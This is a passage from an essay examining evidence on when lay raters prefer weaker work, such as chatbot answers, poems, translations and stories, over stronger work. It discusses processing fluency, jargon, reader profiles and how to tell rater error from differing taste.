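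Other crowd ratings are closer to pure noise. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers rating summaries by language models passed a simple attention check. The researchers had screened the workers, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing, at a total cost of almost £800. They concluded that crowd workers were unsuitable for long tasks that require subjective judgement. Ratings from a group like this are weak evidence of what lay people prefer.

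### When experts prefer the chatbot's answer

Lay people may also prefer legal advice from AI to advice from lawyers. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), participants who didn't know the source of the advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers' advice. The model's advice was shorter, averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read by a standard formula. The researchers suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. This preference would count as ranking weaker advice above stronger advice only if legal experts who read the same advice without knowing its source chose the lawyers' version.

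A study of contract law gives some reason to doubt that lay raters would misjudge chatbots' answers. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who all taught from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students bring to office hours, and the researchers chose 40 of them. Some could be answered by recalling a case or a doctrine, while others were about how the law should apply to new facts or what the law ought to be. Each professor answered some of the questions, and so did two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. NotebookLM had access to the casebook.

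The professors then made 2,918 blind pairwise comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give to a student. In comparisons between a professor's answer and an AI answer, they chose the AI answer 75.33% of the time on average. All 16 judges preferred the AI answers overall, and the lowest rate for any judge was 56%. The judges flagged 3.53% of the AI answers and 12.06% of the professors' answers as harmful, meaning likely to mislead a student or hinder learning.

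Individual professors' results varied widely. One won only 3% of comparisons with the AI systems and another won 51%. The rate at which their answers were flagged as harmful ranged from 1% to almost 40%. The best professors were therefore about as good as the models by their colleagues' standards, and a few weak contributors lowered the human average. The format may also have favoured the AI. The answers were short and couldn't refer to anything said in class, so the professors lost an advantage that a student's own teacher would normally have.

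Surface features may sway professors too. Longer answers and harder-to-read answers won more often. When Salinas and colleagues predicted the AI's win rate from length, structure, tone and other features of the wording, the AI won more often than predicted. This suggests the professors were responding partly to the content. The harm flags are also opinions about the content, and nobody checked whether the flagged answers were wrong.

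It is less certain how far the professors shared a standard. When several of them judged the same pair of answers, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions and 65% to 68% of the time on the other types. Salinas and colleagues see this as evidence of a common professional standard. But two judges choosing independently at random, each with a 75% chance of picking the AI answer, would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). By this rough test, the evidence for a common standard is convincing only for policy questions.

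The study had no lay raters, so it can't show whether students would agree with their professors. It matters here because it provides an expert ranking to compare lay ratings against. Suppose students had compared the same answers and chosen the AI's 75% of the time. A researcher who assumed that professors write better answers than chatbots would have reported a strong inversion, even though the students' overall preference would have matched that of 16 experts.

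Some medical studies have found similar results. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, chatbots scored higher than a group of experts for accuracy and completeness, and gave fewer misleading or potentially harmful answers. The researchers deliberately chose general questions that they expected chatbots to answer correctly. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that AI answers to general questions often seemed more complete or helpful than physicians' answers, while physicians did as well or better in some specialised areas.

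Readers can also mistake an expert preference for a lay one. Barone and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues as finding that 79% of Reddit users preferred ChatGPT's medical answers to physicians' answers. Shekar and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same study, criticise it for considering only experts' views. If they are right, the 79% figure does not measure lay raters' preferences.

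Raters, including inexperienced ones, don't always prefer chatbots' answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' advice about medicines with ChatGPT's in 70 cases. Three evaluators, classed as beginner, advanced and expert, chose the better answer and noted which answers contained factual errors.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found errors in physicians' answers | Found errors in ChatGPT's answers |
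|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
| Advanced | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Expert | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

The beginner reported fewer errors than the expert but preferred the physician's answer in all but one case. This is weak evidence about the public, because there was only one evaluator at each level and the beginner may have had some medical training. But it shows that a rater can miss many errors and still rank the answers correctly if the worse answers have enough visible faults.

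## Why would untrained raters prefer the weaker work?

The most likely reason is that stronger work is often harder to follow, and untrained raters treat ease of reading as a sign of quality. In experiments, people liked pictures more when they could take them in easily, and usually agreed more with scientific claims written in plain language. But those experiments didn't compare works of different quality, and the explanation fits the 2015 poems much better than the AI stories. There may be other causes, though some of them couldn't make raters prefer weaker work on their own.

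### Errors the rater can't see

Raters can't mark down an error they don't notice. This may be why crowd workers who rated Chinese-to-English translations barely distinguished human from machine versions, and why lay readers trusted medical answers that physicians had doubts about. But unnoticed errors alone don't explain why raters would prefer the weaker work. If a professional translation contains two serious mistakes and a machine translation contains five, a rater who notices none of them has no reason to prefer either.

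Untrained raters will prefer the weaker work only if the better work also looks worse in some way they can see. A free translation may keep a sentence's meaning but seem less faithful, which would count against it if crowd workers do prefer literal translations. The cautious chatbot answers that Hosking and colleagues tested had fewer errors but were shorter and sounded less sure.

If this explanation is right, untrained raters should be least reliable when the more polished work is less accurate, and more reliable when they can check the facts. The crowd workers ranked English-to-German translations well, which fits this explanation if they could read the English originals.

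### Low accessibility

Nothing in a poem is hidden from the reader in the way that a mistranslation is, so the 2015 inversion needs another explanation. Lamb and colleagues suspected that the professional poems had low accessibility, meaning that readers without special knowledge found them hard to understand. A simple model shows how this could reverse a ranking:

score = wq × quality + wa × accessibility

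The weights wq and wa add up to 1 and show how much a particular rater values quality and accessibility. As an invented example, suppose a strong poem scores 8 for quality and 3 for accessibility, while a weak poem scores 4 and 8.

| Weights and poems | Strong poem | Weak poem | Strong poem's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 0.8, accessibility 0.2 | 7.0 | 4.8 | +2.2 |
| Quality 0.3, accessibility 0.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 | -2.3 |
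| Quality 0.3, accessibility 0.7, with both poems at accessibility 8 | 8.0 | 6.8 | +1.2 |

In the middle row, the rater recognises that the strong poem is twice as good and gives it credit for that, but still ranks it lower. The weak poem leads by 5 on accessibility and trails by 4 on quality, so it scores higher whenever 5 × wa is greater than 4 × wq, which happens once the weight on accessibility passes 4/9, or about 0.44. Raters can therefore rank weaker work higher even when they recognise quality and value it.

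The bottom row shows the model's prediction when the two poems are equally accessible. The inversion disappears, but the stronger poem leads by only 1.2 because this rater still gives quality little weight. The results for the children's poems match the direction of this prediction. The professionals trailed by 1.17 points for Quality on the adult poems but led by 0.69 on the children's poems.

That lead wasn't statistically significant, so the results for the children's poems also fit a rater who gives quality no weight and scores two equally accessible poems the same. The model also predicts that a poem that is both good and easy will score highest. The professional children's poems didn't, though scores from separate experiments are hard to compare.

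#### Different weights or different difficulty?

Experts may rank the strong poem first because they care less about accessibility, as in the top row. But they could also give each quality the same weight as lay raters do, and find the strong poem easier to understand than lay raters do. An expert who found both poems equally easy would produce the scores in the bottom row. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

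In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, a review of experiments on why people find things beautiful, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) think that training probably both makes complex art easier to take in and makes people pay more attention to the ideas behind a work and to norms of good taste.

*Evaluation of Poetic Creativity* (Chaudhuri, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) provides a little evidence that trained and untrained readers give similar weight to a poem's qualities when judging its creativity. In the study, 96 people rated 36 poems on six qualities, and the 39 with a degree in English literature were counted as experts. Each extra point of aesthetic appeal went with 0.38 more points of creativity among the experts and 0.31 among the others. Surprise and the feelings a poem gave them both counted slightly less for the experts (0.19 against 0.25 for surprise, and 0.12 against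 0.20 for feelings).

These differences are small, and they were no longer significant when the researchers instead defined experts as the 21 people who had been involved with poetry for ten years or more. But a degree is a low bar for expertise. The researchers also gave no separate figures for how much clarity mattered to each group, which would have been the most relevant comparison because clarity is the rating closest to accessibility.

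### Unfamiliar conventions

A reader can understand every sentence of a poem and still miss what makes it good. Someone who has read only rhyming verse may think an unrhymed poem is unfinished, even if its meaning is clear. A plain paraphrase should help readers who find a poem difficult, but it should do little for those who don't know its conventions, who should benefit from reading more of the genre.

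Experiments in Reber and colleagues' review show that exposure to a set of rules can change what people like. Gordon and Holyoak showed participants strings of letters that followed hidden rules. The participants then liked new strings that obeyed the rules more than new strings that broke them. Sollberger and Reber found the same preference with sequences of musical notes.

A comparison of novices and experts also suggests that untrained raters prefer typical work. In an experiment by Smith and Melara, novices preferred the most typical chord progressions and experts didn't. Like those novices, the 2015 crowd workers preferred poems that seemed more typical.

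Letter strings are very different from contemporary poetry, though, so findings about one may not apply to the other. Comparing novices with experts also can't show that training changed anyone's taste, because people who already enjoy unusual music may be more likely to study it.

### Ease of reading taken for quality

Reber and colleagues propose a more general cause, which they call processing fluency. This is how easily a person recognises an object's shape or grasps its meaning. They argue that ease is itself slightly pleasant, and that people mistake this pleasure for a reaction to the object. A reader who finds a simple poem easy to read would then conclude that it is beautiful.

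The best evidence comes from experiments that changed how easily people could take something in without changing the thing itself. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz showed people slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, flashing an outline just before each one, too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the object, people recognised the picture faster and liked it more.

Winkielman and Fazendeiro found a similar result with words. People liked a picture most when it came after its name, such as "dog" before a picture of a dog. They liked it less after a related word, such as "key" before a picture of a lock, and least after an unrelated word.

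The researchers then repeated the experiment with background music. They told some participants that the music might affect their feelings about the pictures, and this group no longer preferred the pictures that followed related words. They told others that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, and this group still had the preference. People therefore seem to judge by the pleasant feeling, but to disregard it once they have another explanation for it.

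The review's own evidence makes the theory harder to apply to poems. Reber and Schwarz varied how strongly circles stood out from their background. People found the clearer circles prettier when they saw them for up to three seconds, but not when they saw them for ten. Raters usually spend more than ten seconds on a poem, so a clear typeface probably matters little, and any lasting effect would have to come from how easy the poem is to understand.

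Reber and colleagues separate beauty from aesthetic value, which they think often requires reasoning about a work. Their theory explains why people might enjoy a weaker poem more, but it explains why raters would rank that poem higher in quality only if they judge quality by how much they enjoy a work. Their review doesn't calculate an average effect size across experiments, so it can't show whether ease of processing has a large or slight influence.

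#### Easy science texts

Research on popular science is closer to the task of rating chatbot answers, because participants judge written claims. In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues gave non-experts arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with everyday words in their place. After reading the everyday version, participants agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to consult an expert.

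The last two findings may help explain why lay raters seldom notice that a task is beyond them. According to The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, the researchers think jargon reminds readers that a topic is complex, while an easy account lets them assume it is simple. The group later used real articles and found the same tendency to agree with popular accounts, although Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objects that the study had only 73 participants.

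In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), another experiment by Scharrer's group, 43 students each read two easy and two difficult short texts about the causes of climate change. All the students believed that people were the main cause. On a 7-point scale, they agreed more with the claims after the easy texts than after the difficult ones (4.40 against 3.87) and rated the texts' authors as more credible (4.33 against 3.49). They also felt slightly less need to consult an expert after the easy texts (4.28 against 4.63), although the paper's wording is the opposite of its averages.

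Easier wording made a difference when the text supported what the students already believed, but had no detectable effect when the text blamed natural causes. For the texts that supported their beliefs, the reported test results imply standardised effects of about 0.5 for agreement and 0.8 for credibility, which psychologists usually call medium and large. Ease may therefore matter less when raters have another reason to doubt the text.

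Larger experiments have given mixed results. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), 179 people who watched animated summaries of research found the plain-language versions more credible and felt more confident about evaluating them. But in a preregistered experiment with 1,467 lay readers, easier wording had no effect on trust, while a more scientific style increased it. In *Ideally Easy and Scientific?*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues point out that most researchers had studied ease and scientific style separately. Some earlier effects of one may therefore have depended on the other.

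#### Easy poems

*Evaluating Poetry*, by Chaudhuri, Pickering and Bhattacharya, tested whether easier poems get higher ratings. Ninety-six students read 25 eight-line poems by established poets, such as Robert Frost and Maya Angelou, without seeing the poets' names. They read each poem for two minutes and rated it on nine 7-point scales. The researchers then estimated how well each rating predicted two of the others, aesthetic appeal and creativity.

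| Rating | Points of aesthetic appeal per extra point | Points of creativity per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | 0.32 | not in the final model |
| Stimulation | 0.20 | not in the final model |
| Positive content | 0.16 | not in the final model |
| Vivid imagery | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Originality | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Usefulness | not in the final model | 0.24 |

Ease of reading was the best predictor of appeal. A poem that a student found three points easier than another tended to score about one point higher for appeal when their other ratings were the same. Originality mattered most for creativity, and ease added little. Lay raters may therefore favour easier poems when asked what they like, but not when asked what is creative. Similarly, the 2015 workers rated the professional poems lower for Quality but higher for Novelty.

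The order of the questions may have exaggerated the contrast, because people often give similar answers to neighbouring questions. Ease came immediately before appeal on the questionnaire, while imagery, originality and usefulness came immediately before creativity. The study is also correlational, so students may have found a poem easier to read because they liked it. All the poems came from established poets, so the study can't show whether ease would lead readers to prefer weak poems to strong ones.

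Ease may still play this role, although one result in the 2023 study seems to contradict it. Clarity correlated moderately with creativity (0.42), but barely predicted it (0.02) once Chaudhuri and colleagues controlled for aesthetic appeal, surprise and the reader's feelings, so they concluded that clarity was redundant. But if clarity makes a poem more appealing, and appeal makes it seem more creative, then controlling for appeal would remove most of clarity's effect.

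### Length and difficult wording

Ease can't explain every lay preference. In the story study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, lay raters preferred the AI stories, which had larger vocabularies and more complicated language. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) acknowledges that some findings in other research on aesthetic preference link preference to ease and others to difficulty.

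Raters may rely on surface features, such as length or technical vocabulary, because these are quick to notice and sometimes correlate with quality. For example, a longer answer often contains more information. If so, padding a text should raise its score, and lay preferences should weaken when the texts are equally long. The law professors also chose longer answers more often, so this explanation doesn't apply only to lay raters.

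In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo provide some of the best experimental evidence that difficult wording can raise ratings. They varied the jargon in scientific explanations across nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some explanations were circular, such as the statement that crushed candy produces light because crushing candy can result in visible light. Others set out each step between cause and effect.

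Adding jargon to the circular explanations made readers rate them 0.68 points more satisfying. Replacing ordinary words with jargon, which kept the length the same, still raised satisfaction by 0.40 points, even though it made the explanations harder to understand. Neither length nor ease of understanding can account for that increase. Invented technical terms also raised satisfaction, and readers can't have learned anything real from those.

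Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. Complete explanations have few gaps to fill, and adding jargon to them either lowered their ratings or made no detectable difference. Lay raters may therefore give weak work credit for content that it only seems to contain.

Even so, raters scored circular explanations with jargon below complete explanations without it. Circular explanations averaged about 2.8 without jargon and 3.5 with it, while complete explanations in plain language averaged 4.4. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is approximate, but jargon seems to have closed less than half the gap.

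People may also take effort as a sign of importance. *The "Name-Ease" Effect and Its Dual Impact on Importance Judgments* reports that people judged research findings less important when the findings felt easier to understand. Its explanation is that people usually work hard to understand important information, so they wrongly infer that information is important if it takes work to understand.

#### Can ease explain the story ratings after all?

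The story and poem results may differ because the raters judged different things. If ease affects a work's appeal more than its perceived creativity, it should have mattered less in the story study, where raters mainly judged creativity. Consistent with this, lay raters' preference for AI stories was largest for creativity, at 1.20 points, and smallest for effectiveness, at 0.63. But they still preferred the AI stories for effectiveness, so the choice of question can't fully explain the difference.

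Reber and colleagues suggest that people take particular pleasure in something that looks complex but turns out to be easy to grasp. A story with elaborate wording and an easily understood plot could have this effect. The lay raters may have enjoyed rich language about familiar events, which would fit their lower scores for stories with unusual meanings. However, they described AI stories as hard to read, which counts against this explanation.

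A researcher could make the theory fit any result. If readers prefer a simple text, the researcher can say that it was easy to read, and if they prefer a complex one, that it was easy to understand. Reber and colleagues recognise this problem and advise researchers to measure how easily people take in each object. Ismayilzada and colleagues counted words and layers of grammar, but these are measures of the text, and a reader may find a long sentence easy. Asking lay raters how hard each story was to follow, before they scored it, would have been a fairer test.

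### One impression across every criterion

Raters may form one overall impression and use it to answer every question, which psychologists call a halo effect. The 2015 workers and those in Hosking and colleagues' study seem to have done this. Hosking and colleagues provide the stronger evidence, because when they changed whether an answer was relevant, its accuracy ratings changed too.

A halo effect can't produce an inversion alone, because it only carries the first impression, right or wrong, into all the scores. But it could turn a difference in enjoyment into a difference in apparent skill. A worker who enjoyed a beginner's poem because it was easy to read might then agree that its author writes with ease.

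The two poetry studies suggest that this effect is real but limited. In the 2023 study, the six ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 out of a maximum of 1, so they tended to rise and fall together. In *Evaluating Poetry*, alpha for all the ratings was 0.76, and appeal and creativity had different predictors. If the students had based every rating on a single impression, ease should have predicted creativity about as well as it predicted appeal. Real links between the qualities would also raise alpha, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the agreement is a mistake.

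### How to separate the explanations

An experiment with explanatory notes would directly test whether accessibility explains the preference. Researchers would start with strong and weak poems, after a panel of poets who didn't know who wrote the poems had confirmed the ranking. Lay readers would then rate each poem either alone or with a note paraphrasing the difficult passages. A different note could explain the poem's conventions, such as why the lines break where they do, but not its content.

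Some readers should also receive an unrelated note of the same length, because people may assume that a poem with notes is important. The weak poems need notes for the same reason. Readers should answer a few questions about the poem's meaning before scoring it, so that the researchers can check whether the paraphrase helped them understand it.

The other explanations call for different changes to the text or the task:

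| Change | Explanation under test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the difficult passages | Low accessibility | Strong poems gain more than weak ones |
| Explain the conventions | Unfamiliar conventions | Strong poems gain even among readers who already understood the content |
| Use a typeface that is harder to read | Ease taken for quality | Scores fall although the words are the same |
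| Pad the text without adding content | Surface features | The longer version scores higher |
| Damage only the rhymes | One overall impression | Scores for imagination fall too |
| Show raters the source text or a list of errors | Unseen errors | Inaccurate versions lose their advantage |

A null result would be more informative for some of these tests than for others. If a difficult typeface had no effect, ease of understanding might still matter, because the effect of visual clarity can wear off within seconds. A null result on the padding test would be stronger evidence that raters don't reward length, since a rater who does should reward it in any text.

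The notes might also narrow the gap without reversing the ranking. In the two-factor model, suppose that a paraphrase raised the strong poem's accessibility from 3 to 6. Its score would rise from 4.5 to 6.6, reducing its gap with the weak poem, which scores 6.8, from 2.3 points to 0.2. It would overtake the weak poem only if its accessibility passed about 6.3. Researchers should therefore measure how much the gap shrinks as well as which poem wins. If readers clearly understood the strong poems better with notes but scored them no higher, low accessibility would be a poor explanation for the inversion.

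## Is the lay ranking wrong, or is it a different standard?

A lay ranking is wrong when it depends on a false belief about the work, such as that a mistranslated sentence is accurate. It reflects a different standard when the raters would keep it after learning the relevant facts. Most studies can't distinguish the two because they recorded which work people preferred without checking whether they would change their minds once corrected, so both views are plausible.

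### The case that lay raters are mistaken

Kaufman and Baer imagine people who speak only English watching foreign films without subtitles and then ranking them. They allow that the viewers might agree with each other, but hardly anyone would accept the result as a ranking of how good the films are, because the viewers missed the dialogue. On this view, someone who reads a difficult poem without training is in a similar position, because they miss qualities that an expert notices.

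The argument that lay rankings are wrong is strongest for originality, which depends partly on facts about other works. An untrained reader may call an image original because they don't know that hundreds of poets have already used it. That reader is wrong about the image's history, whatever their taste.

Experts from different professions also reach similar verdicts without a shared rubric. Kaufman, Baer and their colleagues asked creative writers, schoolteachers and psychologists who study creativity to rate 28 poems and 27 short stories. The groups' ratings correlated at 0.67 to 0.90. This suggests that expert taste is more than a fashion among writers, since the psychologists would have little reason to share such a fashion.

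People with some experience tend to fall between novices and experts. Kaufman and Baer describe a study in which 129 college students rated 680 films, and their ratings correlated at 0.43 with those of professional critics. Ratings by users of film websites, many of them keen amateurs, correlated at 0.65 with the students' and 0.72 with the critics'. This could be because people notice more as they gain experience, but keen amateurs also read critics and may simply pick up their tastes.

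### The case that quality depends on the audience

The opposing view is that calling writing "good" means little without saying whom it is good for. A bedtime story that bores every child is a bad one, even if critics love it. If crowd workers enjoy a beginner's poem more than one from *Poetry*, their scores correctly measure how well each poem suits readers like them, and there is no separate fact about quality for them to get wrong. On this view, experts are just another audience, and their agreement may only show that similar training taught them the same tastes.

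Kaufman and Baer concede that lay ratings might be "indexes of appeal to certain audiences", which could help a children's television channel choose films to promote. They also ask who the experts on a car commercial would be, and their candidates include advertisers, film-makers and people who might buy the car.

Some lay raters seem to have a standard of their own. In Hickey's study of children's musical compositions, second-graders and seventh-graders agreed with each other, but their ratings didn't correlate with those of teachers or music theorists. The two age groups wouldn't have agreed if they had been guessing, although they could have shared a blind spot.

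A single standard is harder to find among adult readers of prose. The general readers Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited agreed with each other about writing quality only slightly more often than chance. If quality is relative to an audience, "general readers" may be too mixed a group to count as a single audience.

Experts might also decide what is good rather than detect it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 317 million preference judgements, adopts a definition of this kind from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, in which a domain is creative when people in the field, rather than preset criteria, determine what its products are worth. Even mathematics and coding qualify, because people decide which code to merge and which work deserves a prize. By this definition, publication in a respected magazine would be part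 of what makes a poem good, and the 2015 study's use of venue would need less defence. But the paper lists voters alongside editors and juries, so the definition leaves open whether the public belongs to the field.

### A separate model for each reader

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) provides the main evidence for the audience view. Marco et al. think studies of AI fiction conflict because their readers value different things. They combined five public datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 raters in total.

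| Texts | Human writers | Raters | How often raters preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses of about 80 words | Contributors to public film databases | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| 1,056 short stories | Average writers | 10 crowd workers | No figure given |
| 65 stories about a fight with a pterodactyl | Writing students | 10 creative writing students | 23.0% |
| 180 film synopses of about 600 words | The novelist Patricio Pron | 6 editors, scholars and instructors | 13.1% |
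| 48 stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

The more expert raters preferred AI less often, but they also compared it with much stronger human writing. Business students compared AI synopses with edited database entries, while critics compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. We therefore can't conclude from the percentages alone that the raters' expertise caused the drop.

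Marco and colleagues went further by modelling each reader's choices:

1. They measured 17 features of every text by computer, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, range of topics, changes of mood and how predictable the text was to a language model.
2. They added up each rater's scores for a text and rescaled the totals, so that the rater's least favourite text got 0 and the favourite got 1. A text halfway between them got 0.5.
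3. They paired texts that the same rater had scored differently and subtracted one text's features from the other's. If the preferred text averaged 25 words a sentence and the other 15, the difference for that feature was +10.
4. For each rater, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the preferred text from these differences.
5. They calculated how much each feature had helped the model to predict the rater's choices, which gave every rater a profile of 17 numbers.
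6. They sorted the profiles into two groups with a clustering program that had no information about who was an expert.

The idea resembles the two-factor model of quality and accessibility, with 17 features instead of two. But a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, predicted choices less well than the random forests did, so the effect of one feature may depend on the others. For instance, a reader might enjoy long sentences only when the words are easy.

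#### The two reader profiles

Most of the business students and crowd workers fell into a group that Marco and colleagues call surface-focused. Their choices depended mainly on sentence length, depth of sentence structure, variety of vocabulary and readability. The AI synopses that the business students tended to prefer had longer sentences than the human ones (28 words against 25) but fewer long words. A taste for elaborate sentences in plain words might help explain why lay raters in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study liked AI stories with complicated language.

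Most of the critics and professional writers fell into the other group, called holistic, whose choices depended more on range of topics, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetorical devices and changes of mood. The human texts they favoured were less cheerful than the AI ones and covered a wider range of topics. The creative writing students split between the two groups.

Readers who focus on surface features don't always prefer AI writing. The crowd workers had much the same profile as the business students, but they scored the human stories higher on every criterion. The AI stories they read came from much older systems, the best of which was a version of GPT-2. This fits the view that a reader's verdict depends on which texts have the features the reader likes.

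#### How well the models predicted choices

Marco and colleagues plot the models' accuracy on a chart but don't state the figures, so the paper supports only the conclusion that random forests did better than logistic regression. They tested the models on pairs that hadn't appeared in training, but they don't say whether the individual stories were new. That matters because a model that has learned that a critic prefers story A to B, and B to C, can easily predict the critic's choice between A and C.

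The amount of evidence per reader also varied widely. An editor who scored 120 synopses could supply up to 7,140 pairs (120 × 119 / 2). A creative writing student who scored 13 stories could supply at most 78, which is very little for estimating the importance of 17 features, so some of the students may be in their group by chance.

#### What the clustering can't show

The study's biggest problem is that none of its five datasets had both lay raters and literary experts, so the differences between the two groups' profiles could reflect different texts or different questions instead of different readers. The 80-word synopses that the business students rated used fewer than two kinds of rhetorical device on average, while the stories that critics compared with *The New Yorker*'s used about ten. The students therefore had little chance to reward rhetorical variety, even if they cared about it.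 They also scored each synopsis for readability and understandability, and those scores went into the totals that the models predicted, so ease of reading very likely affected the results.

The critics' profiles have a different weakness. The critics nearly always preferred the human text, so any feature that separated Pron from GPT-4 would help predict their choices, whether or not they noticed it. For example, GPT-4's synopses were much more cheerful than Pron's, so a critic who disliked them because of their plots would still appear to care about mood.

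The profiles also show how much a feature mattered to a reader, but not whether the reader liked it. A reader who loved long sentences and one who hated them could have the same profile. Marco and colleagues infer the direction from the average features of the texts each group favoured. One of those features, vocabulary, looks unreliable. It is measured by dividing one count by another, so it can't be negative, but its average was -646 for the human synopses and -239 for the AI ones.

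Lay readers and experts may still value different things. When Ismayilzada and colleagues gave both groups the same stories, different features predicted each group's scores. But even if lay readers' preferences were distinct and stable, that wouldn't show whether their ranking is wrong or reflects a different standard, because a reader who overlooks every plot hole would also have distinct and stable preferences.

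### How far experts disagree

If experts detect real qualities in the work, they should mostly agree with each other and with their own earlier verdicts. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they do when judging business ideas. Nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry, scored proposals that AI systems had developed from patents. They rated six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size.

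About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts may reconsider their criteria over time. But they don't report how many scores they compared, and the percentages equal 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8, so they could come from as few as eight scores. Changes of a single point may also be ordinary inconsistency, and they could leave the experts' ranking of the proposals almost intact.

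The evidence on disagreement between experts is indirect. Lin and colleagues measured how often a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the same score as each expert. Before any training, it matched one expert 34% of the time and another 2%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the experts score in very different ways. That is plausible, but each expert had a separate test set, and they don't report how often two experts gave the same proposal the same score.

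The results for individual qualities need similar care. After Lin and colleagues adjusted the model to imitate the experts, it matched the experts' scores for technical validity 36% of the time and for innovativeness only 4% of the time. They think innovativeness is harder because it requires outside knowledge and value judgements. But random guessing on a ten-point scale would be right 10% of the time. The 4% match rate therefore suggests that the model's scores were consistently too high or too low, which could happen even if the experts agreed perfectly.

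The experts also had trouble putting their standards into words. When the researchers gave the model an expert's stated criteria in addition to the expert's professional background, it matched that expert less closely in seven of nine cases. The experts wrote the criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, and a small model may also be bad at applying such instructions. The experts could still be right, since a skilled reader can notice a fault without knowing a rule against it, but unspoken standards make their verdicts harder for anyone else to check.

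When experts disagree about a ranking, the idea that there is one correct order becomes less credible, especially for works of middling quality. Their disagreement is much weaker support for a lay ranking that nearly all of them reject. Experts can also reject the order a researcher expected, as the law professors did when they preferred AI answers to those written by their colleagues.

### Tests that separate error from taste

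Researchers could make progress without settling what quality is, by asking four questions about a particular disagreement.

| Question | Points to an error | Points to a different standard |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the disputed quality? | A source text, record or measurement contradicts the lay raters | Only readers' responses could settle it |
| Do raters change their minds when someone points out a fault? | Most reverse their choice | Most see the fault and keep their choice |
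| Which ranking predicts a later outcome? | The experts' | The lay raters' |
| Whom is the output for? | People who need the quality that the raters missed | Readers with the raters' tastes |

Raters who change their minds after hearing about a fault may be doing so out of deference, so researchers should also point out some invented faults. If the invented faults change just as many minds, the reversals are weak evidence that the real faults matter to raters. It would also be fair to point out faults in the work that the experts preferred.

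Choosing which outcome a ranking should predict can implicitly set the standard for judging it. Kaufman and Baer suggest consulting the Academy Awards to predict which films will influence later film-making, and the People's Choice Awards to predict which will make the most money. They don't test these predictions, but the correct ranking of the same films could differ between the two purposes.

The following examples are invented, and in each one the lay raters prefer the work that experts rank lower.

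#### A poem

In one poem, a woman sorts her father's tools and the reader has to work out that he has died. In the other, which rhymes, she tells him that she misses him every day. Poets prefer the first poem, but lay raters prefer the second.

Very little about this ranking can be checked. Showing that the rhyming poem uses stock phrases would correct a rater who had called it original, but wouldn't prove the poem worse. It would be more useful to tell the raters that the father is dead. If those who thought they were reading about a shed then switch, their first ranking was partly a misunderstanding. Raters who had understood and still prefer the rhymes have a different taste.

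The later outcomes could easily conflict. Families might choose the rhyming poem for funerals, and editors might reprint the other one in 20 years. The lay ranking is probably the right one to use for a sympathy card, but probably not for a poetry magazine.

#### A translation

A French notice tells tenants "L'eau sera coupée jusqu'à jeudi", meaning the water will be off until Thursday. A stiff translation reads "The water will be cut until Thursday". A smoother but inaccurate one reads "Please note that your water supply will be interrupted from Thursday". Lay raters who don't know French prefer the smoother version.

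This ranking is an error by every test. Anyone can check what "jusqu'à" means in a dictionary, and most raters would presumably change their ranking once they knew. The notice is for tenants, and those who relied on the smoother version would expect water on the wrong days. If the smoother version had said "until", the raters would have had a good reason to prefer it.

#### A medical answer

Someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One answer is warm and says that ibuprofen is fine with food. The other is curt and says not to take it without medical advice, because taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding. Lay raters prefer the warm answer.

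The raters are wrong about which answer is safer, because that depends on medical evidence. Their ranking is wrong even by the standard of the intended reader, who is also a lay person, because someone who asks whether a drug is safe wants to avoid being harmed by it. If a pharmacist explained the risk, most raters would probably change their overall choice and still say, correctly, that the warm answer was kinder.

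The outcome test could also expose a flaw in the experts' scoring. If many patients who read the curt answer found it off-putting and took ibuprofen anyway, the lay raters would have responded to a real fault that physicians missed by scoring only accuracy. The warm answer would still be worse, since it recommends the dangerous choice, but a warm answer with the correct advice might protect more patients than either.

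## What happens when lay preferences rank or train AI systems?

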